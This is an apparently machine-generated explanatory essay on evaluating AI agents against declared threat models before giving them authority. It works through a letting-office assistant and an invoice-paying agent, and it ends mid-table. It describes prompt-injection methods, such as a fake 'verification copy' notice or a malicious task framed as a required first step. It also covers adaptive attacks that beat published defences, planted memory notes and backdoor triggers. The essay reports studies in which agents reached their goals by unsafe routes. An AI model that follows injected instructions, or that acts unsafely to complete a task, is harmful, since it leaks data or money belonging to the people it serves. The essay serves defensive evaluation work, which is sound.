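# Testing AI systems against a declared threat model before giving them authority

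## What a threat model is and why ordinary testing is not enough

A threat model is a statement of who or what could make a system fail, what access, knowledge and resources they would have, and what its writers assume to be true. Security engineers have long written threat models for ciphers, networks and software. They now also write them for AI agents, which are systems that run on large language models and can read mail, change code or move money on someone's behalf. Before giving an agent that power, a person needs evidence that it will stay within certain limits even when somebody tries to push it past them, and that evidence is of little use until it is clear which attackers it covers.

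Suppose a letting office wants an AI assistant to read its incoming mail, answer tenants and send them documents from their files. Permission to do this is delegated authority, because the assistant's actions have real effects and it takes them on the office's behalf. The office requires that the assistant never send one tenant's documents to anybody else. This is a required property, a testable statement of what a system must always, never or only rarely do. In its threat model, the office writes that an attacker can send the office any email and knows which product it uses, but has no staff password and cannot alter the software. It also assumes that the tenants' addresses on file are correct. If the office writes all this down before testing begins, it has a declared threat model.

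A consultant then tests the assistant as the evaluator, the person who produces or checks the evidence. The owner of the office is the authoriser, who decides whether to switch the assistant on and is responsible for that decision. In a small firm one person may do both jobs, which risks letting someone who wants the assistant running judge its tests.

### Average behaviour and worst behaviour

Suppose the consultant runs the assistant on 10,000 messages from last year's mail, and it handles 9,990 (99.9%) correctly. The ten errors are small, such as a wrong greeting, and none breaks the required property.

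Suppose also that the assistant has an unnoticed flaw. Whenever a message contains a paragraph that looks like a notice from the office's own filing software and asks for a "verification copy" of a tenant's file, the assistant sends the file to whatever address the paragraph gives. No tenant has ever written such a paragraph, so the 10,000 messages contain none. An attacker who finds the wording can get any file he wants, every time. Even then, the assistant's average accuracy would barely change. If he sends 20 such messages in a year, he gets 20 tenants' files, but the assistant makes only 30 errors in 10,020 messages and still handles 99.7% of its mail correctly.

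The two kinds of test measure different quantities. Write $f$ for the system, $x$ for an input and $L(f(x))$ for the harm that follows. Ordinary testing estimates the average harm,

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim O}\,[L(f(x))],$$

where $O$ is the distribution of ordinary inputs. Security depends on the worst harm,

$$\max_{x \in S} L(f(x)),$$

where $S$ is the set of inputs that the threat model allows the attacker to send. $O$ does not appear in the second expression. How rarely an input turns up by chance has no bearing on the matter once someone is choosing it.

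More random testing closes the gap very slowly. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences for machine-learning systems, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a single failure. They also point out that a few hundred or a few thousand samples are often enough to estimate an average, but testers can rarely compute the worst case exactly and have to search for it. A search that finds nothing may have been a poor one, so although one successful attack refutes a claim of security, a failed attack supports the claim only to the extent that the attacker was competent.

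Searching for the worst case is useful even where nobody expects an attack. Carlini and colleagues argue that if a capable adversary cannot cause a failure on purpose, one is unlikely to happen by chance. This argument covers only the inputs the adversary could have tried, not faults in other parts of the system. Ordinary tests are still needed, because an assistant that refused every message would never leak a file but would be useless. For this reason, Carlini and colleagues ask evaluators to report performance both with and without an attack.

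### Attacks on systems that read text

The false notice in the letting office's inbox is a prompt injection, in which a third party plants instructions in data that an AI system reads. This works because a language model receives its developer's instructions, the user's request and the outside data as a single run of text, with no dependable boundary between them. In a jailbreak, by contrast, the user gets a model to do what its developer forbids. Prompt injection is usually the more pressing worry when an agent has delegated authority, because the attacker doesn't need an account, only a way to put text where the agent will read it. Jailbreaks also matter when an agent talks to outsiders, as the letting office's assistant would with its tenants.

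Evaluators can try either technique with static or adaptive attacks. Static attacks are fixed in advance without regard to the system under test, and often come from a published list. Adaptive attacks are revised in response to the defence and the results of earlier attempts. The choice can change whether a defence appears to work. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested two defences against prompt injection on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel and banking tasks. One defence, Spotlighting, marks the trusted text with special symbols. The other, Prompt Sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model focused on it. Static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while an automated search that kept revising its attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences. One of the attacks that beat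 Prompt Sandwiching presented the malicious task as a step the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted, so repeating the user's request did not help. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports a similar jump in attack success, from 11% to 81%.

These percentages are attack success rates, a term that can mean either the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the goal or the share of scenarios in which he reaches it at least once. Suppose a tester makes ten attempts in each of ten scenarios, and exactly one attempt per scenario works. The attack success rate is 10% when counted by attempt and 100% when counted by scenario. An attacker who can freely resend an email cares about the second figure. The number of attempts the threat model allows him is part of his attacker budget,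 along with time, computing power and skill.

### Where the practice comes from

The practice of assuming a well-informed enemy goes back to military ciphers. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for a cipher that an army could rely on for a long time. The second was that the system must not depend on secrecy and could fall into enemy hands without harm. He meant secrecy of the tables, code books and devices, not of the key, which correspondents can change. He reasoned that too many people in an army would hold the equipment and that any engagement might compromise it.

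Under Kerckhoffs's rule, the evaluator of an AI agent assumes the attacker knows which model the agent uses, what instructions it has and how its filters work. Carlini and colleagues adopt the rule and add that anything a defender still wants to keep secret must be easy to replace and impossible for an attacker to extract by querying the system. A password can meet both conditions, but a hidden instruction to the model fails the second if users can get the model to repeat it.

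Kerckhoffs also considered how long a cipher should withstand attack, which would now count as a question of attacker budget. Some experts of his day thought a field cipher had to resist for only three or four hours, because orders in war soon go out of date. Kerckhoffs disagreed for two reasons. Some messages keep their value for longer, such as those from the commander of a besieged town to the army coming to relieve it. And an enemy who has worked out one message can immediately read every later one in the same key. The second reason also applies to AI agents. An attacker may need a week to find wording that works but only a minute to reuse it, so the attacker budget in a threat model has to include the time spent searching.

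Modern cryptographers turned this outlook into definitions. In *Introduction to Modern Cryptography*, Katz and Lindell give the general form, in which a scheme is "secure if no adversary of a specified power can achieve a specified break". They make assumptions about the adversary's power but not his strategy, because attempts to foresee strategies have often failed. Specifying the break takes as much care as specifying the power. When they ask students to define secure encryption, the students often begin by saying that nobody should be able to recover the key, but a scheme that ignored the key and sent the message in plain text would meet that definition.

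A correct proof can also rest on wrong assumptions about the world. Katz and Lindell describe encryption schemes with sound security proofs, which engineers then implemented on smart cards. Attackers deduced the key by measuring the card's power consumption, which the definition of security had not taken into account. Katz and Lindell still think the definition was worth having, because it made it possible to identify what had gone wrong.

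Bellare (1999), in *Practice-Oriented Provable-Security*, shows how exact such a statement can become. One of his examples concerns message authentication, in which the sender attaches a tag that lets the recipient check who sent the message and that nobody has altered it. For one widely used method, an attacker who runs for time $t$ and sees $q$ correctly tagged messages can forge the tag on a new message with a probability of at most

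$$\varepsilon + \frac{3q^2n^2+1}{2^{l}}.$$

Here $l$ is the block length of the underlying cipher in bits, $n$ is the number of blocks in a message, and $\varepsilon$ is the chance of telling the cipher apart from a random function with about the same effort. With 64-bit blocks and 16-block messages, the second term is roughly 0.005% after about a million messages ($2^{20}$) and about 1.2% after sixteen times as many. A user can tell from this bound how far to trust the method and when to change the key. Nobody can derive such a bound for the behaviour of a large language model, so AI evaluators use the same form of statement but must rely on test results for much of its content.

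Most AI threat models now follow a scheme from adversarial machine learning, the study of deliberate attacks on learned systems. Carlini and colleagues ask for the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. In their main example, image recognition, the goal might be any wrong label or one particular wrong label. Knowledge ranges from "white-box", which covers everything about the model including its internal parameters, to "black-box", which covers only the model's responses to queries. A typical limit on capability is that the attacker may change no pixel by more than a set amount. For the letting office, the goal is to obtain a tenant's file, the knowledge is of the product and its instructions, and the capability is sending email. The US standards institute NIST (2025) still uses these headings in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, and adds another for the attacker's objectives.

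### Why the declaration comes before the test

A claim that a system is "robust" has no fixed meaning without a threat model. The person making it can dismiss any successful attack as out of scope, and a critic can refute it just as easily by supposing an attacker who rewrites the model's internal parameters. Carlini and colleagues argue that a scientific claim must be falsifiable, meaning that some possible experiment would contradict it, and that the threat model determines which experiments count.

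Writing the threat model after the test brings back the first problem and makes it harder to spot. Say the consultant makes 200 attempts on the letting office's assistant, including 60 in which she hides instructions in an attached PDF. Fourteen attempts succeed, all of them among those 60. The vendor remarks that tenants seldom send attachments and suggests that the threat model should cover only the text of messages. The report can then truthfully list no successful attacks in 140 attempts, even though attackers can still attach PDFs. If the office had declared its threat model before the test, nobody could have dropped the 60 attempts without leaving a trace.

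Revising a threat model is legitimate when the system has changed. If the office sets its mail server to strip attachments, attackers can no longer deliver them and the threat model can drop that capability, provided someone tests that the stripping works. Katz and Lindell similarly warn that designers who define security only after building a scheme risk stopping when their patience runs out instead of when they have reached the goal, and testers face the same temptation.

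A threat model can be declared and still be a poor one. *Omni* (2020), which proposes a defence that combines several models, leaves adaptive attacks out of its threat model. Because the paper states this limit, readers can judge it, and Carlini and colleagues had written the year before that tests against non-adaptive attacks are of very limited use. The declaration also protects the defender. According to Carlini and colleagues, an attack that exceeds the stated limits is worth knowing about and does not break the defence, since nobody claimed the defence would stop it. But the tenant whose file has leaked will not care whether the attack was in scope, so the authoriser has to ask separately whether the declared attacker resembles the likely ones.

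### The form of a result

A result an authoriser can use has five parts: property P holds against attacker A, within budget B, under assumptions C, with confidence D. For the letting office, it might read as follows.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Property P | The attacker's chance of getting any tenant's documents is at most one in ten |
| Attacker A | An outsider who can send any email and knows the product and its instructions, but has no password |
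| Budget B | One skilled person, one working day, 50 emails |
| Assumptions C | Addresses on file are correct; nobody has broken into the mail server; the vendor has not changed the model |
| Confidence D | 95% |

The one in ten is part of the property and describes the attacker's chance of success. The 95% describes the evidence. It means the evaluator used a method that would give false assurance at most one time in twenty. This accounts for chance in the test results, but not for a consultant who is less inventive than the real attackers or a kind of attacker the office forgot to list.

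A threat model can depend heavily on its assumptions. *Security Considerations Guidelines* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003) sets out an "Internet threat model" for people who write the Internet's technical standards. The model assumes that the computers at either end of a connection have not been compromised, because protection is extraordinarily difficult once one of them has been. An engineer quoted the passage approvingly in a mailing-list thread, *what is a threat analysis?* (2005). The assumption was sensible for designing network protocols, but it doesn't help the letting office, where the false notice arrives intact over a secure connection and causes trouble when the assistant reads it.

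How high D can go depends on where the protection sits. An opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine argues that AI allows only statistical assurances, whereas programmers can reliably prevent the older problem of commands hidden in database queries. That is a fair description of the model's own behaviour. Ordinary software outside the model that blocks a forbidden action can support a firmer claim, sometimes a proof, and the remaining doubt then moves into C. Either claim lapses when one of its assumptions fails. If the vendor replaces the model overnight, the letting office's result describes a system it no longer runs, and a safety case (the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use) that relied on the result needs new evidence.

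## Describing the authority and the properties it requires

To state what a system must never do, people first need a list of what it can do. Suppose a company wants an AI agent to pay its suppliers. The agent reads about 20 emailed invoices a day and pays them from a company account, with limits of $2,000 per payment and $10,000 per day. It can also answer suppliers' questions by email. Finance staff handle any invoice above the limits and keep a list of approved supplier accounts, which the agent can read but not change.

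An agent's authority is everything it could do with the access it holds, whether or not its job calls for it. If an agent pays invoices through a company bank login that can also open new accounts, it has the authority to open accounts, even though nobody intends it to. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) argues that this authority determines how much harm a prompt injection can do. For example, an attacker can trick an agent into emailing confidential documents only if the agent can send email.

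### Taking the inventory

For the invoice agent, the inventory might look like this.

| Item | Invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Tools | Read and send mail from the invoices address; look up the approved list; make a payment |
| Data | Invoices, supplier records, the company's account number, balance and past payments |
| Credentials | A bank login limited to payments from one account; a mailbox password |
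| Money | $2,000 a payment, $10,000 a day |
| Reversibility | Can undo a note on an invoice; can seldom recover a payment; cannot unsend an email |
| Duration | Every working day until the company withdraws the authority |
| Actions a day | About 20 payments, plus replies to suppliers |
| Passing it on | Not to any other agent |

Most of these headings have counterparts in *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a proposal by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, three researchers at Google DeepMind. The paper argues from research on human organisations and computer security, and reports no experiments. It proposes that how freely someone delegates a task should depend on features such as its duration, its cost, the resources it needs, how easily somebody can check the result, and whether anyone can undo it. It classes a financial trade, a deleted database and an email to an outsider as irreversible,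 and a drafted email as reversible. The company therefore has to record reversibility for each action rather than each tool, because an AI system can both draft and send emails from the same mailbox.

Tomašev and colleagues also want agents to ask for explicit confirmation before any irreversible or high-consequence action. If the company applied that rule strictly, finance staff would have to confirm all 20 payments and every email, and the agent would save them little work. The company has instead chosen to approve each supplier's account once and cap the amounts. This takes less staff time, but nobody looks at an individual payment before it goes out.

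The caps also allow larger losses than they seem to, because the greatest possible loss is roughly the daily limit multiplied by the number of days before somebody notices. A thief who controls the agent can reach the $10,000 daily limit with five payments of $2,000. He can take $200,000 if nobody notices until staff reconcile the account after 20 working days, or about $50,000 if they check it weekly. This maximum holds only if ordinary software outside the model enforces the caps, since an attacker may be able to get the model to ignore a limit that exists only in its instructions.

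A list of separate permissions can also miss what an agent could do by combining them. Muruaga describes an agent that may read confidential documents and send external email. Each permission is reasonable on its own, but together they let the agent leak the documents. He therefore describes an authority in four parts: the resources an agent may touch, the types of action it may take, the classes of data it may handle, and the pairs of actions it may not combine. The invoice agent has such a pair, because it reads account data and writes to suppliers. The company can't simply forbid the combination, since answering a supplier who asks "have you paid me yet?" requires both.

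Tomašev and colleagues recommend that an agent delegating work to another agent hand over only the part of its authority that the smaller task needs. An invoice agent that used a second agent to read scanned documents would give it the scan but not the bank login. The company has ruled out any such delegation, which also means it doesn't have to test a second agent.

The inventory should also record how much a person is involved. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which designers intend an agent to work without its user. They treat it as a design choice, separate from how capable the agent is and from how many tools it has. An agent with nothing but a calculator can run all day unsupervised, while one with many tools may stop to consult its user. Their five levels are named after the user's role:

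1. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help.
2. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent.
3. A consultant gives advice while the agent leads.
4. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential.
5. An observer can watch, and can switch the agent off in an emergency.

The invoice agent is at level 4. Feng and colleagues warn that, at this level, users who have stopped paying attention may approve whatever appears, and an agent may not reliably recognise which actions are consequential. The company avoids the second problem by sending invoices to staff based on the invoice amount, which software can check without any judgement from the model. Staff may still approve those invoices without paying attention.

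An autonomy level is a poor substitute for this description because different scales define the levels differently. On one of the scales collected in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), level 3 means that a person and an AI work as equals, which is close to level 2 on Feng and colleagues' scale. Autonomy alone also doesn't determine how risky an agent is. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) scores agents on autonomy, reversibility and how far the damage could reach. It puts an agent that makes irreversible external payments with little review in a different risk tier from one that drafts internal memos, even if both run on the same model.

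A written inventory also makes it possible to compare two versions of an authority. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) counts one authority as contained in another only if the first is no more permissive in any respect. Suppose the company lowers the limit per payment to $1,000 and raises the daily limit to $15,000. Neither version contains the other, so the company can't call the change a reduction and rely on its old test results.

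### From losses to properties

Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, derive the required properties using a method adapted from safety engineering in fields such as aviation. They list everyone the system affects, what each person values, and what each would lose if the system failed to respect those values. They then identify which system behaviour could cause each loss, and write requirements to address the losses that matter enough.

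Their example is an agent that resolves calendar clashes. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the time of a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and tells the user's colleagues why. There is no attacker, and every tool has worked correctly. The user values privacy, so one requirement is that notices contain no private information without the user's permission. The colleagues value knowing about changes, so another is that the agent notify them promptly.

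For the invoice agent, the same method gives four properties, each meant to prevent one harm. The company could lose money to a thief (P1) or through ordinary mistakes (P2), outsiders could learn about the company's account (P3), and staff could see a problem and be unable to stop it (P4).

| Property | What counts as a breach |
|---|---|
| P1: The agent never pays an account that finance staff have not approved | One payment to an account that was not on the approved list when the payment went out |
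| P2: Ordinary errors cause fewer than 1 wrong payment in 500 | A long-run rate of 1 in 500 or more, counting wrong amounts, duplicates and bills the company did not owe |
| P3: The agent never discloses account data to outsiders | An outsider learns more about the account than honest handling of the invoices would reveal |
| P4: The agent stops within one minute of a stop command | A payment instruction reaches the bank more than 60 seconds after the command |

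The statement "the agent is secure" would cover all of this, but it is too vague to test, because two people could watch the same payment and disagree about whether the agent had passed. Doshi and colleagues draw a similar distinction between a requirement, which a model may interpret in its own way, and a specification that software can check. They turn their privacy requirement into a rule that each email must exclude data private to its recipient, and that anything derived from private data is at least as private. So far they have checked their rules only on a formal model, not on a working agent.

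When a language model turns a company's policies into checkable rules, someone who understands the policies still has to read the rules. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) report in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a review of 38 studies, that on one benchmark only 24.8% to 34.2% of such translations into a formal planning language kept the intended meaning.

A testable property is usually narrower than the loss that prompted it. The company wants never to pay a fraudster, but no test can check that directly, because fraudsters don't identify themselves. P1 instead requires that any account the agent pays be on the list, which a test can check. If a fraudster persuades finance staff to add his account, the agent can pay him without breaching P1. The company must therefore record the assumption that staff approve accounts correctly.

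### Why the four properties need different evidence

P1 is a prohibition, so a single breach refutes it. *From Evidence to Action* (2026), which introduces a test set for agents that use tools, gives such rules a convenient form. A consequential action $a$ has a set of requirements $R(a)$, and

$$\text{Supported}(a) \iff \forall r \in R(a),\ r \text{ is established before } a.$$

For a payment, $R(a)$ might be that the account is on the list, the amount is at most $2,000 and the day's total stays within $10,000. This is stricter than P1. An agent that pays first and checks the list afterwards fails even if the account is approved, because the next account may not be. The evaluators score the tool calls and their effects with ordinary software rather than a language model. They tested ten combinations of model and surrounding software, and the best handled 67.2% of cases correctly.

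P2 limits the rate of wrong payments. At 20 payments a day, 500 payments take 25 working days, so the company is accepting a little under one wrong payment every five weeks. It can tolerate these errors because an honest supplier will usually refund a duplicate, whereas a thief will not return anything. Because P2 concerns a rate, neither one wrong payment nor a week without errors is enough to show whether it holds. The result also depends on which invoices the evaluator uses, since neat PDFs will probably produce fewer errors than the crooked scans in the company's real mail. P2 covers only ordinary errors, because an average error rate can't be used to predict what an attacker can cause.

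P3 limits where information may flow. Searching every outgoing email for the account number can miss a violation, because the agent could reveal the number by answering "yes" or "no" to a supplier who asks about it one digit at a time. A better test compares two runs that differ only in the secret. If the outsider sees the same thing in both, he has learned nothing about the secret.

Read strictly, though, that test would forbid the agent to do its job, because a supplier learns from every payment that the account held enough money to cover it. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing the agent with a reference agent that does the same task under the same controls but never obeys untrusted content. The real agent is secure if an attacker can't use prompt injection to learn anything he couldn't have learned from the reference agent. A supplier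 who receives $1,500 learns that the balance was at least $1,500, but he would have learned that from the reference agent too. If he can get the real agent to reveal the exact balance, the agent has breached P3.

P4, the control property, depends on what "stop" means. Shajari describes a trading agent whose order is waiting in a queue when its limits are cut. A program that treats the queued order as already approved will still carry it out. An invoice agent could fail in the same way, with the model halted but three payments still on their way to the bank, so P4 counts payments reaching the bank. Even a perfect stop limits only how long the agent can keep spending, and an agent under an attacker's control could spend whatever remained of the day's $10,000 within the minute.

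Switching everything off is also a blunt response. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) lists six others: pause the agent, refer the decision to a person, narrow the agent's permissions, change the action, postpone it, or undo it. Staff need to know what the agent has done to choose between them, so the company needs a record of each payment that the agent can't alter. The record must include the invoice, the account, the state of the approved list and the time. Without it, nobody could check P1 or P2 once the agent was working.

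A company can use a published list of security properties to find any it has overlooked. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) reviews 66 studies of threats to agents and adds six properties to the traditional confidentiality, integrity and availability. Of the six, "action and authorization integrity", which means staying within delegated authority, corresponds closely to the company's P1, and "oversight and accountability" corresponds closely to P4. P3 falls under confidentiality. Physical safety isn't relevant to an agent that only pays bills.

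The other three concern what happens inside the agent before it acts. Goal integrity means it keeps pursuing the objective its owner gave it. State and knowledge integrity means nobody has tampered with its memory or the records it relies on. Interaction and trust integrity means it gives each message only the authority its sender has. The company might not need separate properties for these, because it loses nothing until a payment or disclosure occurs, but they affect how it should test P1. If an attacker plants a false note in the agent's memory on Monday and the agent acts on it on Thursday, a test that starts fresh with every invoice will miss the attack.

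### Requiring the agent to be useful

An agent that refused every invoice would satisfy P1 to P4 but be useless. A specification therefore needs liveness properties as well as safety properties. *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals* defines safety properties as requiring that a program never enter some bad state, and liveness properties as requiring that it eventually reach a good one.

Researchers who test agents against prompt injection now commonly report both usefulness and security. *RAISED* (2026), for example, gives the share of tasks an agent completes with no attack, the share it completes under attack, and the share of cases in which the attacker succeeds. Without the first two figures, readers can't tell how much a defence reduces the agent's usefulness. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) criticises an older test set, InjecAgent, for this omission. Usefulness under attack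 also matters in itself, because an attacker who can't steal from the company may settle for stopping the agent from paying suppliers.

Separate rates for task completion and attack success don't show how often an agent completes its task safely. Suppose an agent completes its task in 90 of 100 attacked cases and the attacker succeeds in 10. The agent did the job safely 90 times if those 10 are the cases in which it failed its task, but only 80 times if it completed its task in all 10. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) therefore counts the cases in which the agent finishes the task and the attack fails. This figure shouldn't replace the attack success rate, because the remaining cases could be failed tasks, such as unpaid invoices, or successful attacks, such as thefts.

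An agent can complete a task without doing it safely. *OSGuard* (2026) added a hazard, such as a file the agent might overwrite, to each of a set of computer tasks that an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 could already complete. The agent completed 62.2% of the modified tasks safely and reached the goal by unsafe means in the other 37.8%. Adding a second model as a guard did not change the safe share. The guard corrected one unsafe run and halted another, but it also halted a run that had been going well.

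Blocking unsafe actions may not be enough for an agent to complete its task safely either. Dantas and colleagues report that in *The Verifier Tax* (2026), a study of agents that carry out transactions, a checker could block 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly because they found other unsafe routes. The finding rests on this study alone, and Dantas and colleagues want others to repeat it before anyone relies on the numbers.

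The company therefore adds a usefulness requirement alongside P1 to P4. The agent must pay at least 90% of valid invoices within its limits by the end of the next working day, even on days when somebody is attacking it. At 20 invoices a day, that leaves staff with about two valid invoices a day. Requiring 100% would be a mistake, because the agent would have to pay every invoice it was unsure about in case it was valid.

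## Naming the adversaries

The company's four properties describe what must not happen, but not who might try to make it happen. P1, which forbids payments to unapproved accounts, may be easy to keep when suppliers only make honest mistakes and hard to keep against a fraudster with weeks to experiment. It is impossible to keep against someone who can rewrite the agent's software. A test of P1 therefore needs an adversary declaration, which describes the attacker precisely enough that two evaluators would test against the same one.

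| Field | What it records | The invoice agent's adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Who he is and how he relates to the company | A fraudster outside the company, working alone |
| Goal | Which property he wants to break | A payment to his own account, which staff have not approved (P1); he would also take account data (P3) |
| Point of entry | Where his input reaches the agent | One approved supplier's mailbox, which he controls |
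| Knowledge | What he knows about the system | The agent's design: its model, instructions, tools, filters and payment limits |
| Skill | What he can do with that knowledge | He knows the published attacks on language models and can adapt them |
| Time and equipment | What he can spend | Three weeks, an ordinary computer and paid access to the same model |
| Attempts | How often he can try on the real system | 200 malicious invoices, after which the company blocks the mailbox |
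| Feedback | What he sees after each attempt | The agent's replies, and whether any money arrives |
| Limits | What he cannot do | Enter company systems, change the approved list, alter the agent or use a second supplier's mailbox |

An attacker budget of 200 attempts is generous. The company gets about 20 invoices a day from all its suppliers, so a fraudster who prepared for a week and then sent 200 over ten working days would double the traffic, and somebody would probably notice before he finished. The company would rather overestimate the budget and make the test harder than underestimate it and get a misleading result.

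The limit of 200 applies only to the real agent. The fraudster knows the design and can pay for the same model, so he can build a copy and practice on it as often as his time and money allow. He may run thousands of trials before he sends his first real invoice.

Feedback matters because an attacker who learns how he failed can do better next time. The adversary in Muruaga's paper on bounding agents' authority can observe which actions succeed and which fail, and uses this to find the limits of what the agent may do. The invoice fraudster sees more, because the agent also answers questions by email. The company could make the replies less informative, but it can't hide a successful payment from the person who receives it.

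The last field needs as much care as the others, and copying it from a published threat model can go wrong. Muruaga assumes that the attacker cannot break into the software that enforces permissions, forge cryptographic signatures, or operate across session boundaries. The first two assumptions suit the invoice agent, but the third does not if the agent starts a new session for each invoice, because the adversary works across 200 sessions and learns from each one. He may also be able to plant false notes in the agent's memory.

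### The main classes of attacker

Tallam's threat model for business agents lists five classes of attacker: users, people who plant content, compromised tools, other agents, and insiders. It doesn't cover the integrity of the model itself, so a company that wants a full list has to add people who tamper with training data or weights (the numbers a model learns in training).

Outsiders who plant content control something the agent reads, such as an email, a web page or a document, but don't control the agent itself. The invoice fraudster is one of them. A test against him doesn't cover a stranger who merely knows the invoices address, because a test against one attacker covers another only if the first is at least as strong in every field. The fraudster has two advantages: his messages come from a sender the company expects, and he can imitate the supplier's past correspondence. But the stranger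 can open a new email address each time the company blocks one, so he isn't held to the fraudster's limit of 200 attempts. The company therefore sets its mail server to pass on only messages from approved suppliers' addresses, and adds that rule to its assumptions.

Malicious users are adversaries who give the agent its tasks, and they usually attack with jailbreaks. Who they are depends on the product. Anyone can use a public chatbot, but only finance staff give the invoice agent instructions. Tallam puts stolen credentials in the same class, since a thief with a clerk's password can do whatever the clerk can.

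Insiders already hold some authority and misuse it. They often don't need to attack the AI. A clerk, for example, can add his own account to the approved list, and payments to it then don't breach P1. An insider can also help somebody outside. A clerk who tells the fraudster how soon staff check the bank account increases the likely loss without touching any system. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guide for developers of powerful models, recommends that they consider such help when they assess who might steal a model.

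A compromised tool returns false results or does more than it should. Suppose somebody has altered the program that checks accounts against the approved list, so that it returns "approved" for every account. The agent then pays the thief while following its instructions exactly, and no improvement to the model would help. The attacker may have got in through the software vendor, in which case every customer of that vendor has the same problem.

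Another agent becomes a threat when it is malicious or under an attacker's control and exploits authority that other agents have passed to it. The company has ruled out delegation, so none of its own agents can do this. But a supplier may use an AI agent to write its invoices, and an attacker who takes over that agent can send whatever he likes. To the company this looks the same as a hijacked mailbox, and the same test covers it if the attacker is no better equipped.

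An attacker who tampers with training data or weights does so before the company receives the model. He may install a backdoor, which makes the model behave normally until it encounters a trigger, such as an odd phrase in an invoice. An evaluator who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to find it. CAISI named hijacking and backdoors in a request for evidence on the security of agents. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, it also asked about uncompromised models that still threaten security. Those have no attacker, so an adversary declaration can't cover them.

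### Scoring an attack by the effort it takes

The Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408), an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, gives the company a way to compare the attackers it has named. The developer first writes a document stating the threats the product must resist and the assumptions it depends on. A threat consists of an attacker, something of value and what the attacker does to it. Assumptions may concern only the product's surroundings, because the evaluation has to check the product's own behaviour. So the company may assume that staff keep the approved list correctly, but not that the model ignores instructions hidden in attachments.

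Evaluators then score each attack by the effort it requires. The points below come from the Common Criteria Maintenance Board's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022). The ISO edition has the same technical content, according to the Board's *Errata and Interpretation for CC:2022 (Release 1) and CEM:2022 (Release 1)* (2025). In the example scored here, the declared adversary spends a week finding text that makes his copy of the agent pay an unapproved account, then two weeks sending versions of it from the supplier's mailbox until one works.

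| Factor | Points available | The invoice attack | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0; a week 1; two weeks 2; a month 4; rising to 19 for more than six months | Three weeks | 4 |
| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; several kinds of expert 8 | Proficient | 3 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 | Treated as public | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited access 0; less than a day 1; less than a month 4; a month or more 10 | Two weeks' use of the mailbox | 4 |
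| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; several kinds of bespoke 9 | An ordinary computer and simple scripts | 0 |
| Total | | | 11 |

A total of 0 to 9 counts as Basic, 10 to 13 as Enhanced-Basic, 14 to 19 as Moderate, 20 to 24 as High, and 25 or more as Beyond High. A lower total means an easier attack. This attack totals 11, so it needs an attacker with Enhanced-Basic potential. If it succeeds, the company can still claim that the agent resists Basic attackers, but not that it resists stronger ones.

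One judgement about the knowledge score can change the result. The table above gives no points for the secrecy of the agent's instructions because the company follows Kerckhoffs's rule. But the company shares those instructions with its vendor in confidence, so they would count as restricted information under the methodology, worth 3 points. The total would then be 14, or Moderate, and the same successful attack would no longer disprove a claim that the agent resists Enhanced-Basic attackers.

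The score can also drop overnight, so it describes an attack only as of a certain date. If the fraudster posts his wording online, the next attacker needs no skill, no preparation and less than a day with a supplier's mailbox, and his attack scores 1. The Common Criteria Maintenance Board notes more generally that freely distributed attack tools can make expertise unnecessary.

The Board's worked example is a login protected by a four- to six-digit number. In the worst case the user picks four digits, and the rules against repeated digits and simple sequences leave 5,026 possibilities. The system lets an attacker make 60 guesses an hour, so he needs 2,513 guesses on average, or about 42 hours, and the attack scores 1. The evaluator can work this out by counting the possible numbers, without attacking anything. An attacker limited to 200 guesses would succeed about 4% of the time. Nobody can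 make the same calculation for 200 malicious invoices, because nobody knows what share of all possible wordings would fool the agent, and the fraudster chooses each one based on the result of the last.

The scheme has no separate factor for attempts or feedback, two of the most important fields in a declaration for an AI agent. It accounts for attempts only indirectly, through time and access. The Board says its values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for particular technologies. ENISA, Europe's cybersecurity agency, has published one such adjustment, *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), which considers access to samples of the device separately from the window of opportunity. Evaluators of AI agents would need a version that scores attempts and feedback. Until they have one, the total of 11 is useful for comparing attacks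 on the same agent but much less useful for comparing an agent with a smart card.

The Board also acknowledges another weakness in adding up points for one attack at a time, which is that flaws that are hard to exploit separately may be easy to exploit together. If one trick gets the agent to reveal how it checks accounts and another uses that information to get round the check, the evaluator has to score the combination.

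### Grading the attacker by capacity

A Common Criteria score starts from a particular attack, but a company deciding whom to defend against hasn't found any attacks yet, so it needs to grade the attackers themselves. RAND, an American research institute, sorts attackers into five grades of operational capacity in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report on how AI developers can prevent the theft of their models.

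| Grade | Operations it covers | Examples |
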